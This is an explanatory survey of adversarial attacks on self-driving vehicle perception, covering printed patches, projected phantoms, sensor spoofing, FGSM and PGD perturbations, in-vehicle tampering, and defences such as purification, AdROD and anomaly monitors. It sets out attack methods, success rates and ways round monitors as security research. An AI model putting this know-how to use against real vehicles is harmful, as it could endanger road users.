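# Identifying the type of attack on a self-driving vehicle's perception and choosing a matching defence

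## How a vehicle's perception works and how it can be attacked

A self-driving vehicle's perception software turns sensor data (camera images, laser and radar echoes, satellite positions) into a description of the road and the objects on it. Planning software uses this description to pick a path, and control software turns the path into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so someone who corrupts perception can change how the vehicle drives without touching the controls.

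*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies published between 2019 and 2025, sorts attacks on vehicle perception into 20 methods. About three quarters of the studies offered either no defence or one aimed narrowly at the attack they described. One proposed improvement is a monitor, which is software on the vehicle that checks the driving system as it runs, identifies the type of attack and selects a matching response.

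### From the camera to the wheels

The path from camera to wheels is easiest to follow on a small vehicle. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, used two research vehicles, the JetRacer and the Yahboom ROSMaster X3, which follow a track at one to two metres per second using a single camera. The camera takes 30 frames a second, each 640 by 480 pixels. Software keeps the lower half of each frame, where the road is, shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels and rescales the colour values. The processed image goes into ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network that Nguyen and colleagues modified to output two numbers, the coordinates of the point in the image that the vehicle should head for. A proportional controller converts these into a steering command, turning the wheels more sharply the further the point is from the centre.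 The motors receive a new command every 50 milliseconds. The network has 33 milliseconds to process each frame, and the full sequence from camera to wheels must take less than 100 milliseconds, or the steering becomes unstable.

Full-size vehicles have more processing steps between the camera and the controls. An object detector marks signs, cars and pedestrians in each frame, a tracker links those detections across frames, and a planner works from the tracked objects. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines nine open-source driving agents, which are complete driving programs written for the CARLA simulator. In six of them, the network predicts waypoints, a short list of positions the vehicle should pass through, and in most of these six a separate controller works out the steering and throttle. Two of the agents also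 have a rule that steers the vehicle towards the next GPS target if the waypoints stray too far from it.

Many vehicles also carry radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Fusion software combines these with the camera, either by merging the raw data or by comparing the detections from each sensor. Tesla's driving systems deliberately leave out lidar and radar, according to *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025), a survey of 237 papers.

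An attacker can interfere with this path at five points: the scene in front of the camera, the sensor, the pixels after capture, the network's output, and the timing of the whole loop.

### The attack classes

An attack class is a group of attacks that act on the same point of the system in the same way. In two of the classes, the attacker alters the scene around the vehicle. In a patch attack, the attacker prints a pattern computed to mislead a neural network and fixes it to a sign, a road surface, a vehicle or clothing. Some patches hide a real object from the detector, while others make it report an object that is not there. In a phantom attack, the attacker projects a picture of a lane line or pedestrian onto a surface, or inserts a road sign into the video on an advertising screen. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested two commercial driver-assistance systems,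 the Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, and found that both treated a depthless image lasting a few milliseconds as a real object. A stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds within a billboard advertisement made the Tesla stop in the middle of the road. The network in a phantom attack may be working exactly as its designers intended, because the image does show the object that the network recognises.

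Sensor spoofing feeds a false signal to the sensor itself. Lasers can add points to a lidar's picture of its surroundings or remove them, and radio signals can do much the same to radar. Cameras can be spoofed too. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews an attack in which Yan and colleagues aimed a laser at a camera that reads its image row by row. The beam left a coloured stripe across the image, and the software misread the colour of a traffic light.

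The remaining classes of attack act inside the vehicle's computers. A digital perturbation alters the pixels after the camera has captured them, usually by amounts too small for a person to notice. A man-in-the-middle attack intercepts and alters messages between components. The attacker can add noise or blur to the images passing from the camera to the network, or replace them with a synthetic picture of a road. The attacker can also leave the images alone and change the steering value that the network sends to the controller. A denial-of-service attack disrupts the timing of the data without changing its content. It delays or drops frames, or floods the computer with requests, so that the controller acts on an old view of the road.

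These classes overlap. Ma and colleagues, also in the 2026 taxonomy, altered camera images so that the detector reported many fake objects, and tracking them all slowed perception down. In simulation, the attack made the vehicle crash 95% of the time. The method is an adversarial perturbation but the effect is closer to denial of service, so a monitor that classifies attacks by their symptoms could reasonably choose either class.

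### Computing a perturbation: FGSM and PGD

Two methods of computing digital perturbations recur throughout this literature. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simpler one, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image as a list of pixel values, and $y$ is the correct answer for it, such as the label "stop sign" or the right point to steer towards. $\theta$ is the network's internal weights. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, how quickly the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to its direction, plus or minus one. FGSM thus moves every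 pixel value by the same small amount, $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction makes the network's answer worse.

These small changes matter because their effects add up across many inputs. In a purely linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the perturbation shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than $\varepsilon$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are linear enough to be affected in the same way, and they changed an image network's classification with a perturbation about the size of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image.

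Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack. In slightly expanded notation:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the step size, normally much smaller than $\varepsilon$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, usually all those that change no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. If a step takes the image outside the allowed set, the projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ brings it back, usually by clipping each pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow curves in the loss that FGSM misses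 by taking a single step in one direction. However, each PGD step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network.

Adversarial training generates adversarially perturbed images during training and teaches the network to produce the correct output for them. It is the best-known form of generic hardening, a defence that is always on, whatever the attack.

Attack settings are important when interpreting experiments. On the small vehicles, Nguyen and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 1 in rescaled colour units, or about 57 of the 255 brightness levels, which is easily visible. Their PGD started from a random point within that range and took ten steps of 0.01. These steps can change a pixel value by at most 0.1, so most of the change probably came from the random start rather than the gradient. Their PGD is therefore likely a weaker attack on steering than the name suggests, though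 it still takes the computation of ten steps.

### Attackers outside and inside the vehicle

An outside attacker has no access to the vehicle's software but can change the scene or beam signals at the sensors. Patches, phantoms and most sensor spoofing are outside attacks. A post-compromise attacker already has access to the vehicle's software or internal network, so they can alter pixels, rewrite messages and delay frames.

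Most published work assumes something closer to the outside attacker. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, 41 manipulate the input to the sensors. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues kept only the 21 papers that showed a failure of the whole vehicle, and listed 12 of them as outside attacks. They caution that most of these attackers need full knowledge of the neural network, since the gradient in the formulas above depends on its weights $\theta$. Attacking with a printed patch takes more effort if the attacker must first obtain the manufacturer's model or build a close imitation of it.

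By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues assume an attacker who has the network's weights, can read and change traffic between the vehicle's components, and controls timing, but cannot tamper with the hardware. This is a demanding assumption. An attacker who can rewrite steering commands may well be able to rewrite a monitor's readings too, unless the monitor runs on separate, protected hardware. It is also not obvious why such an attacker would use FGSM instead of changing the steering value directly. The best explanation is stealth, because a subtly altered image leaves a record that looks like an ordinary error by the network.

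### When a fooled network leaves the driving unchanged

An attack can fool a detector without causing a traffic violation. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed stop signs carrying the strongest published attacks and filmed them from the road at distances of 4 to 45 metres. They then fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controller. The most effective attack hid the sign from its detector 71% of the time, but no attack made the car run the sign in ten runs at each tested speed between 25 and 35 miles an hour.

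The attacks failed because they did not reliably hide the sign at the distances that matter for braking. At 30 miles an hour, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Just outside that range, at 15 to 20 metres, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames under one typical attack, and the tracker drops an object only after a run of misses. Part of the 71% was also not due to the attack, because beyond 20 metres that particular detector missed the clean sign as well. When the same team redesigned the attacks for the distances that matter, violations rose from none to around 70% of runs on average. The earlier attacks were designed for the wrong distances, so their failure doesn't prove that the full system is safe.

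*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from testing existing sign-hiding attacks on four production car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect, although attacks on one function of certain cars succeeded up to 100% of the time. The paper attributes much of the resistance to the cars' memory, which stores a detected sign until the car has passed it. A hiding attack therefore has to work for the whole time the sign could be detected, whereas the same memory helps an attack that makes a false sign appear, because it has to succeed only once.

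Simulated tests of complete agents support the same conclusion. Wong and colleagues found that patches designed to stop the vehicle often worked across different agents, whereas patches designed to steer it also had to overcome the controller and the GPS rule. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani (2026) put patches on pedestrians in CARLA. The car never stopped in ten runs with one pedestrian, or with two standing still, but it stopped in up to half the runs when two pedestrians moved in coordination.

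So a monitor that raised an alarm at every misread frame would react to many attacks that never alter the driving. But this natural resistance does not help against a post-compromise attacker who changes the command after perception, tracking and planning have finished.

### What the monitor has to establish

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles an hour when a roadside screen flashes a stop sign for 125 milliseconds, about four camera frames. The object detector reports a sign and the planner prepares to brake.

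Detection means deciding that something is wrong, without identifying what. Here the vehicle perceives a stop sign where the map has none, and that conflict is enough to raise an alarm. Diagnosis identifies the affected sensor or component. Lidar, radar and GPS agree with the map, and only the camera's output conflicts with it. Attribution identifies the type of cause, which may be an attack class, a fault or the environment, but not the attacker. In this case the frames arrived on time, and the sign appeared in the raw image, had no depth and vanished almost at once. Together these observations point to a phantom rather than a printed fake, altered pixels or a dirty lens.

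The car can then ignore that sign and keep using the camera for everything else. If someone had tampered with the image software instead, the car should not trust anything from the camera. If frames were arriving late, it should discard the old ones and slow down. If the car detects an attack but can't identify its type, it can only switch to a fallback, a simpler and more cautious mode of driving. If that fallback is an emergency stop, the attacker gets the result the phantom was meant to produce.

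The central claim of work on attack-aware monitoring is that knowing the class of an attack allows a better response than generic hardening. Nguyen and colleagues argue for this based on the distinct traces that attacks left in their vehicles' steering, processing time and frame rate. They also matched each attack with a countermeasure but did not test any of them.

The claim holds only if three things are true. First, the classes of attack must produce measurements that can be told apart on a moving vehicle, both from each other and from the effects of faults and weather. Second, how well each response works must depend on the class of attack. If slowing down worked equally well against all of them, identifying the class would add overhead and no benefit. Third, the diagnosis must arrive in time. If a monitor takes one second to reach a diagnosis, a car at 30 miles an hour travels more than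 13 metres in that time, nearly as far as the 15 metres it needs to brake.

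## Why one general defence does not suit every attack

The strongest reason to identify the type of an attack is that defences can conflict. Training a network to resist one kind of attack can leave it no safer against another, and sometimes makes it less safe.

The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, networks that assign one label to a whole picture. There are fewer tests on driving software, and their results complicate the argument.

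### Average and worst-case risk

Researchers sort attacks on image classifiers by perturbation type, a rule that limits how the attacker may change the image. Under the $\ell_\infty$ rule, which FGSM and PGD usually follow, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_1$ rule, the sizes of all the pixel changes may add up to at most $\varepsilon$, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot. The $\ell_2$ rule falls between the two and limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Other perturbation types rotate, shift or warp the image. All of these are digital perturbations, so any conflict between them arises within a single attack class, which excludes projected images and delayed frames.

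Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether one network can resist several types at once. For a classifier $f$ and a set $S$ of allowed changes, the adversarial risk is the share of images on which some allowed change makes the classifier wrong:

$$R(f;S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{r \in S}\, \mathbf{1}\{f(x+r) \neq y\}\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label and $r$ the attacker's change. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the classifier is wrong and zero when it is right. With $n$ perturbation types $S_1, \dots, S_n$, there are two natural ways to combine the risks:

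$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(f;S_i), \qquad R_{\text{max}} = R(f;\, S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n)$$

Average risk treats each attack type as equally likely, while worst-case risk assumes that the attacker picks the most damaging type for each image. Suppose one type can fool a classifier on 20 images out of 100 and another on 30. The average risk is 25%. The worst-case risk is 30% if the 20 images are all among the 30, and 50% if the two groups don't overlap. Worst-case risk is the better measure for security, since a real attacker can choose the type. Most papers report it as union accuracy, the share of images that a classifier gets right whichever type the attacker uses.

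### A proof that robustness must be traded off

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in a simple statistical setting no classifier can resist both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks. The setting has two equally likely answers, "sign" and "no sign", and two kinds of clue. A single strong clue is either +1 (sign) or −1 (no sign) and is usually correct. There are also many weak clues, which are so noisy that each is almost useless alone, but they are reliable together.

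Suppose the strong clue is right 95% of the time and there are 100 weak clues. Each weak clue averages +0.2 when there is a sign and −0.2 when there isn't, with random variation of about 1 either way. Adding up the weak clues then gives the right answer about 98% of the time.

An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who may change every clue by up to 0.4 can shift each weak clue from an average of +0.2 to −0.2, so that the weak clues point to the wrong answer. The same attack only lowers the strong clue from 1 to 0.6, which is still positive. An $\ell_1$ attacker whose changes may add up to 2 can apply them all to the strong clue and turn +1 into −1. Applying them to the weak clues would only lower their sum from an average of 20 to 18. A classifier that uses only the strong clue therefore keeps its 95% accuracy against the $\ell_\infty$ attack and drops to zero against the $\ell_1$ attack, while one that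 adds up the weak clues stays at about 96% against the $\ell_1$ attack and drops to about 2% against the $\ell_\infty$ attack.

A cleverer combination of the clues doesn't help. When an $\ell_\infty$ attacker alters a scene with a sign, the strong clue still indicates a sign and the weak clues indicate none. When an $\ell_1$ attacker alters a scene without a sign, the result is exactly the same: a strong clue for a sign and weak clues against it. The two altered scenes are statistically identical, but their correct answers are opposite. Let $p$ be the probability that a classifier answers "sign" to this combination, and let $q$ be the probability that it answers "sign" to the reverse one, where only the weak clues indicate a sign. Its accuracies against the two attacks then sum to

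$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p - q) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + q - p) = 1.$$

Any improvement against one attack makes the classifier worse against the other by the same amount. Its average risk across the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than that of a classifier that labels every input "sign".

If the classifier were given the attack type, it could rely on the clues that the attacker had not changed. But the proof covers every way of processing the image, including a program that first predicts the attack type from the image and then picks a specialised classifier. In this setting, only evidence from outside the image would help, such as a second sensor or a record of tampering.

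Real attacks may be easier to tell apart. Tramèr and Boneh note that rotating a small photograph leaves black pixels at its edges, which would be enough to choose the right specialised model. They also chose the attack sizes in the proof so that each attack could completely reverse its clues. They describe other settings in which one classifier can resist both types. The theorem shows that a conflict can be unavoidable, but it does not establish how large the conflict is for real images.

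### Training one network against several types

On real images the conflict is milder. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A network trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks scored 71.0% against them but 16.4% when the attacker could also use $\ell_1$ changes. They then trained one network on whichever attack was more harmful for each picture, and it scored 61.1% when the attacker could use either type. Without any conflict, it could have scored at most 66.2%, which is what a network trained only against $\ell_1$ attacks scored against them. Training one network for both types therefore lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

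Attackers can also combine types. A network trained against both $\ell_\infty$ noise and rotation had a union accuracy of 65.7%, but this fell to 56.0% when the attacker combined a smaller rotation with weaker noise. Such a combination would also be hard for a monitor to identify, because it doesn't fit any single type.

Training a network against one type of attack can make it less accurate against others. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran 32 attacks of five types against networks trained on 100 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs. Training against strong elastic deformation, which warps the picture, generally improved accuracy against strong warping but lowered it against every other type.

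Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, improved defence against three types of attack at once by changing how PGD generates training examples. At each step, their method tries an $\ell_\infty$, an $\ell_2$ and an $\ell_1$ change, keeps the one that raises the loss most, and continues from there. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network reached 47.0% union accuracy, compared with 40.6% for the best earlier approach.

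Comparing the general network with specialists, each trained against one type of attack, gives less support for matching the defence to the attack. Against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the $\ell_\infty$ specialist scored 50.7% and the general network 48.0%, so identifying every such attack correctly and using the specialist would have gained less than three points. Against $\ell_2$ attacks, the general network scored 64.3%, higher than the $\ell_2$ specialist's 61.6%.

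Progress since then has been gradual. Jiang and Singh's *RAMP*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, starts from a network that already resists $\ell_\infty$ attacks and trains it further on $\ell_1$ attacks. When the network still classifies a picture correctly under $\ell_\infty$ attack, RAMP penalises any difference between its outputs for the two attacked versions, to preserve its earlier robustness. On a small network under a demanding set of attacks, RAMP reached 44.6% union accuracy and the 2020 method reached 43.9%, a gap no larger than the variation between training runs. Larger networks brought more improvement, with RAMP reaching 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. Against attack types absent from training, its union accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 26.1%.

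*S2O* (2026) extends Jiang and Singh's framework with a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights, and reports the best union accuracy so far at two combinations of attack sizes. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each input to a suitable mix of specialised sub-networks, and raised union accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories from 37.5% to 39.7%.

These figures are low for a safety system. Even the best CIFAR-10 network fails on almost half of the pictures when the attacker can choose the type of attack. But the specialists also fail often, so a monitor that switched between them would be choosing among weak defences.

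### Comparing defences on driving software

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared defences on two driving tasks. One was estimating the distance to the car ahead with Supercombo, the neural network inside Comma.ai's driver-assistance program OpenPilot. The other was finding stop signs with YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. They altered recorded images and video and did not test a moving vehicle, so the results cover only perception.

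The attacks were random noise, FGSM, Auto-PGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size) and one attack designed for each task. CAP-Attack adjusts a patch over the car ahead from frame to frame, and RP2 computes a sticker-like pattern for a sign.

The simplest defences process the image before it reaches the network. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and randomisation resizes the image, pads it or adds noise. Chen and colleagues also retrained the networks on images altered by either one attack or a mixture of four. For the stop-sign detector, they tried contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar internal features for different versions of the same image. Last, they purified images with a diffusion model, a generative network that can redraw an image without the perturbation.

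The table gives their results for four of the defences. The stop-sign score, mAP50, measures detection accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the real sign enough. The distance figures are average errors in metres for cars within 20 metres, and a positive error means the estimated distance is too large.

| Task and attack | No defence | Median blurring | Randomisation | Mixed adversarial training | Diffusion |
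|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign: random noise | 70.5 | 94.6 | 83.0 | 90.6 | 99.5 |
| Stop sign: FGSM | 72.7 | 85.5 | 75.6 | 88.6 | 97.8 |
| Stop sign: Auto-PGD | 95.1 | 98.8 | 93.4 | 87.9 | 99.5 |
| Stop sign: RP2 | 89.0 | 89.5 | 87.4 | 82.0 | 93.7 |
| Distance: random noise | 0.3 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.3 | −1.1 |
| Distance: FGSM | 18.3 | 17.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Distance: Auto-PGD | 34.5 | 25.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
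| Distance: CAP-Attack | 29.6 | 25.6 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 8.4 |

For stop signs, diffusion scored best against all four attacks, so identifying the attack would not have changed the choice of defence. But diffusion took one to two seconds per image, which is too long for a moving car. Among the defences fast enough to use, the best one depended on the attack. Training on Auto-PGD images worked best against random noise (98.9), and training on noisy images worked best against FGSM (89.3). Median blurring, at about 20 milliseconds per image, was best against Auto-PGD, and contrastive learning was best against RP2 (93.3). Some of these defences led by less than one point.

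The clearest case of a defence doing harm is also in the stop-sign tests, where a detector trained on RP2 images scored 40.8 against FGSM, compared with 72.7 for the undefended detector. A detector given mixed training scored lower than the undefended one against Auto-PGD and RP2, but it also found a larger share of the signs, so it isn't clear that the training made it worse. The attack strengths are also hard to compare, because random noise damaged stop-sign detection much more than Auto-PGD, which is normally a far stronger attack. The noise was probably much larger.

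The type of attack mattered less for distance estimation. At close range, the error with mixed adversarial training was within 1.3 metres of that with the best defence against each of the three computed attacks. The distance to the car made more difference. Randomisation worked well within 40 metres, but it made cars 60 to 80 metres away appear more than 20 metres too close. Median blurring did little at close range but kept the average error for those distant cars to about two metres. A vehicle could therefore choose fairly well between these two defences using only a rough estimate of distance, without identifying the type of attack. It would still need to detect that an attack was under way, because randomisation added more than four metres of error at close range when there was only harmless noise. These figures are all averages in which over- and underestimates partly cancel, so errors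 in individual frames may be much larger.

### Making purification fast enough

Purification usually starts by adding random noise to the incoming image, which drowns out the attacker's computed pattern. A diffusion model then removes the noise over many small steps, often hundreds, and passes the cleaned image to the original network. This is a general defence because it requires neither retraining that network nor knowing the attack. If it handles most image attacks well, its slowness is the main reason to look for a more selective defence.

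*Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)* (Savva, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) describes a compressed purifier from GuardAI, a European research project on AI for small on-board computers. The purifier needs fewer steps because its sampling method takes larger jumps between noise levels. The team also trained a smaller model to imitate the original, then fine-tuned it. The resulting purifier is over 85% smaller than the original and runs up to 60 times faster on graphics processors and on a Jetson Xavier NX, a compact computer used in robots and drones.

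Accuracy under attack rose from 55.7% to 74.3%. The attack was adaptive, estimating gradients through the purifier and averaging over its random noise, which makes the result more convincing than a test with attacks computed against an undefended network. However, the task was image classification, where the example was a ship misread as a car, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to finding signs or judging distances on a road.

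Other groups have also worked on speeding up purification. *LightPure* (2024) reports real-time purification on a Jetson Orin Nano, another small board, and *DBLP* (2025) also uses distillation to cut the number of denoising steps. If the purifier that Chen and colleagues tested could be accelerated 60 times, it would take 17 to 33 milliseconds per image, roughly the interval between camera frames. Nobody has shown this for that purifier, but its delay of one to two seconds no longer looks like a lasting obstacle to using it. GuardAI is also developing a recommender that selects defences to suit the threat.

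### A detector that changes with every frame

AdROD (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) generates new detectors for every frame, so an attacker who computes a patch in advance can't know which detectors the patch will have to fool.

In AdROD, a small network called a hypernetwork turns random numbers into adjustments to the weights of an ordinary detector. If $\Theta$ is a layer's original weight matrix, the adjusted matrix is $\Theta' = \Theta + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices that the hypernetwork produces. Producing these instead of the full matrix cuts the hypernetwork from 635 million parameters to about 10 million. The same random numbers determine how AdROD shuffles the pixels within each four-by-four block of the image. The shuffling breaks up the attacker's pattern, and each generated detector learns to process images shuffled in its own way.

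The defence needs to vary both the weights and the shuffling. A strong patch attack hid stop signs from the unmodified detector in 73% of images. Varying only the weights reduced this to 61%, varying only the shuffling to 50%, and varying both to 20%.

AdROD runs ten of these detectors on each frame and compares their outputs. A patch rarely fools all ten, so the system treats strong disagreement about whether an object is present as a sign that something is hiding a real object, and it keeps the doubtful detection. Training uses only clean images. On clean images, mAP50 falls only from 56.2 to 54.1.

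Wu and colleagues compared AdROD with six other defences in ten digitally applied patch attacks on stop signs, people, traffic lights and cars. AdROD had the lowest attack success rate in four tests and the second lowest in the other six, where a more specialised defence did better by between half a percentage point and seven points. But a specialised defence could fail badly against other attacks. For example, a detector trained against patches on stop signs held the success rate of those attacks to between 9% and 19%, but patches on people still succeeded about two-thirds of the time. Even a monitor that always picked the best of the other defences would therefore have beaten AdROD by only a few points in six tests and done worse than it in the other four.

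AdROD's results in physical tests are good but uneven. It reduced the average attack success rate to 2.5% in a test with a printed patch on a stop sign and a camera on an approaching vehicle. The undefended detector missed the sign every time between eight and four metres. In recordings from a separate security challenge, with a different camera and a vehicle moving at 20 kilometres an hour, the attack still succeeded in 22% to 31% of cases, down from over 70%. An adaptive attacker who knew the whole design except the random numbers did only slightly better than one who ignored the defence, with highest success rates of 26% and 20% respectively.

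Running all ten detectors on a Jetson AGX Xavier cuts the frame rate to 5.4 frames a second, from about 67 with the unmodified detector alone. Wu and colleagues therefore built an on-demand version, which runs the ordinary detector and a tracker at nearly full speed. It activates the generated detectors only when a tracked object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, because real objects usually shrink, pass behind something or leave the picture gradually. This version averages 13.9 frames a second under attack.

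In simulated approaches to a patched stop sign, both versions prevented every missed stop at speeds up to 35 kilometres an hour. At 40, the on-demand version occasionally failed because it had too few frames to establish a track. It can also fail if the patch hides the sign from the start, because there is then no track to lose.

The on-demand version has to detect an attack but not identify its type, since the vanished object is enough to activate the defence. *ARES* takes the same approach with a different detector, switching to a slow, certifiably robust one only when it detects an attack. Designs like these remove one argument for identifying the attack type, which is that a strong general defence takes too much computation to run all the time.

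### Where the attack type still matters

The case for using specialised defences against patches that hide objects is now fairly weak, because AdROD comes close to them or beats them. Faster purifiers may do the same for subtle pixel changes. Identifying the exact kind of patch would gain a few points at most, and a wrong identification could lose far more.

General defences against misleading images are much less useful against other classes of attack. A purifier would probably leave a projected stop sign in place, because there is no perturbation to remove. Wu and colleagues exclude fake objects from AdROD's scope and assume that the attacker can't alter the digital image stream. An attacker who has already compromised the vehicle might read the random numbers as AdROD generates them. Such an attacker could also delay the frames or rewrite the steering command, and neither a purifier nor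 AdROD would address this.

Even so, a vehicle may be able to cover several classes of attack without identifying which one it faces. It could run a separate narrow defence for each: generated detectors for hidden objects, timestamp checks for late frames, and cryptographic authentication for altered commands. If these defences need little computation and don't interfere with one another, they can all stay on.

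A vehicle needs to identify the attack when defences against different attacks require opposite actions. AdROD keeps doubtful detections because they may be real signs that a patch is hiding. Against a phantom, the safe choice is to discard a doubtful detection, so AdROD's rule could help an attacker who wants the vehicle to accept a false sign, although Wu and colleagues did not test this. The sign memory in production cars has the same weakness. When only some detectors report a stop sign, the vehicle has to either brake or continue, and the right choice depends on which of the two attacks is under way.

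## What a monitor on the vehicle can measure

A vehicle deciding whether to brake for a doubtful stop sign needs evidence about what caused the detection. The object detector's output is not enough, because it can be much the same for a phantom and for a real sign with a patch on it. A monitor also has to measure something else, such as the pixels, the network's internal activity, the load on the computer, how objects move through the scene, or how the vehicle itself behaves.

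Researchers have built monitors based on each of these signals. Most detect only that something is abnormal. One identifies the type of attack, but it can distinguish just three.

### Pixels and network activations

A perturbation too small for a person to notice can give an image a combination of pixel values that real photographs almost never contain. In *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows*, a bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Gasimov (2026) used this fact to build a monitor for traffic-sign recognition. The monitor runs alongside the sign classifier and estimates how probable each incoming image is, given the clean signs in its training data.

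It does this with a normalizing flow, a network made only of reversible steps. The flow $g$ turns an image $x$ into an equally long list of numbers, and training adjusts it until the lists from clean images follow a standard bell curve. The anomaly score of a new image is

$$A(x) = -\log p_Z\big(g(x)\big) - \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

Here $p_Z$ is the density of the bell curve, so the score rises as an image lands further from the centre. The determinant measures how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. Without it, the flow could make every image look probable by squeezing them all towards the centre. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, which engineers can set from clean images, without any examples of attacks.

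Gasimov compared two versions, one that reads only the image's three colour channels and one that also reads activations, the numbers that a layer inside the sign classifier passes to the next layer. The tests covered all 72 combinations of four sets of signs (American, German, Slovenian and computer-generated), six classifiers and three attacks (FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD). The attacks could change each pixel value by up to a tenth of the brightness range. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

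The pixel-only version scored at least 97% on German signs, but as low as 80% on Slovenian ones. The version with activations scored higher in 39 of the 72 combinations, including 30 of the 36 on American and Slovenian signs, while the pixel-only version scored higher in all 18 on German signs. Which version detects more attacks therefore seems to depend on the images, although Gasimov concludes that the pixel-only version is better.

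Those results used activations from the classifier's first layer, and detection got worse when Gasimov took them from deeper layers. According to the thesis, this is because a successful attack makes the deep activations resemble those of some other, ordinary sign, so the attacked image looks normal at that depth.

Speed is the stronger argument for the pixel-only version, which added 0.3 milliseconds to each classification, while the version with activations added 3 to 22. Some of the flow's calculations grow with the square of the number of channels, and one layer of activations can add a hundred channels to the original three. Gasimov ran the experiments on powerful graphics cards such as the RTX 4090 and H100, which no small vehicle carries.

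Both versions output a single number, so they can raise an alarm but not identify the cause. The tests covered only digital perturbations. Gasimov points out that a small patch might barely change the statistics of the whole image, and that an attacker who knew about the monitor could compute a perturbation that fools the classifier and keeps the anomaly score low.

### Adding measurements of the model and the computer

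A monitor could also combine several kinds of measurement, so that one might detect an attack that another misses. Bouhlal and Brust, in *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, tested this at the German Aerospace Center. Their network marks ships in satellite photographs, a task far from driving, but it ran on an embedded computer, the Jetson AGX Orin.

For every photograph they recorded three groups of measurements:

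- From the image, they took brightness, texture, the amount of fine detail, and the error that appears when software compresses the image again as a JPEG.
- From the model, they took the average, peak and spread of the network's ship probabilities, along with the processing time of its operations.
- From the hardware, they took memory use, processor load, temperature and power consumption, sampled every 10 milliseconds.

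They altered the photographs in ten ways: FGSM, PGD, and random noise, blur, scattered black and white pixels, and inverted colours, each of the last four at two strengths. For each alteration, they trained separate classifiers to tell 10,000 altered photographs from 10,000 clean ones, holding back 30% for testing.

The image measurements had an accuracy of at least 99.2% for every alteration, while the hardware measurements were no better than guessing. The model measurements fell in between, with an AUROC of 89% for PGD, 71% for FGSM and only 53% to 57% for blur. Nearly all of the model measurements' value came from the ship probabilities, not the processing times.

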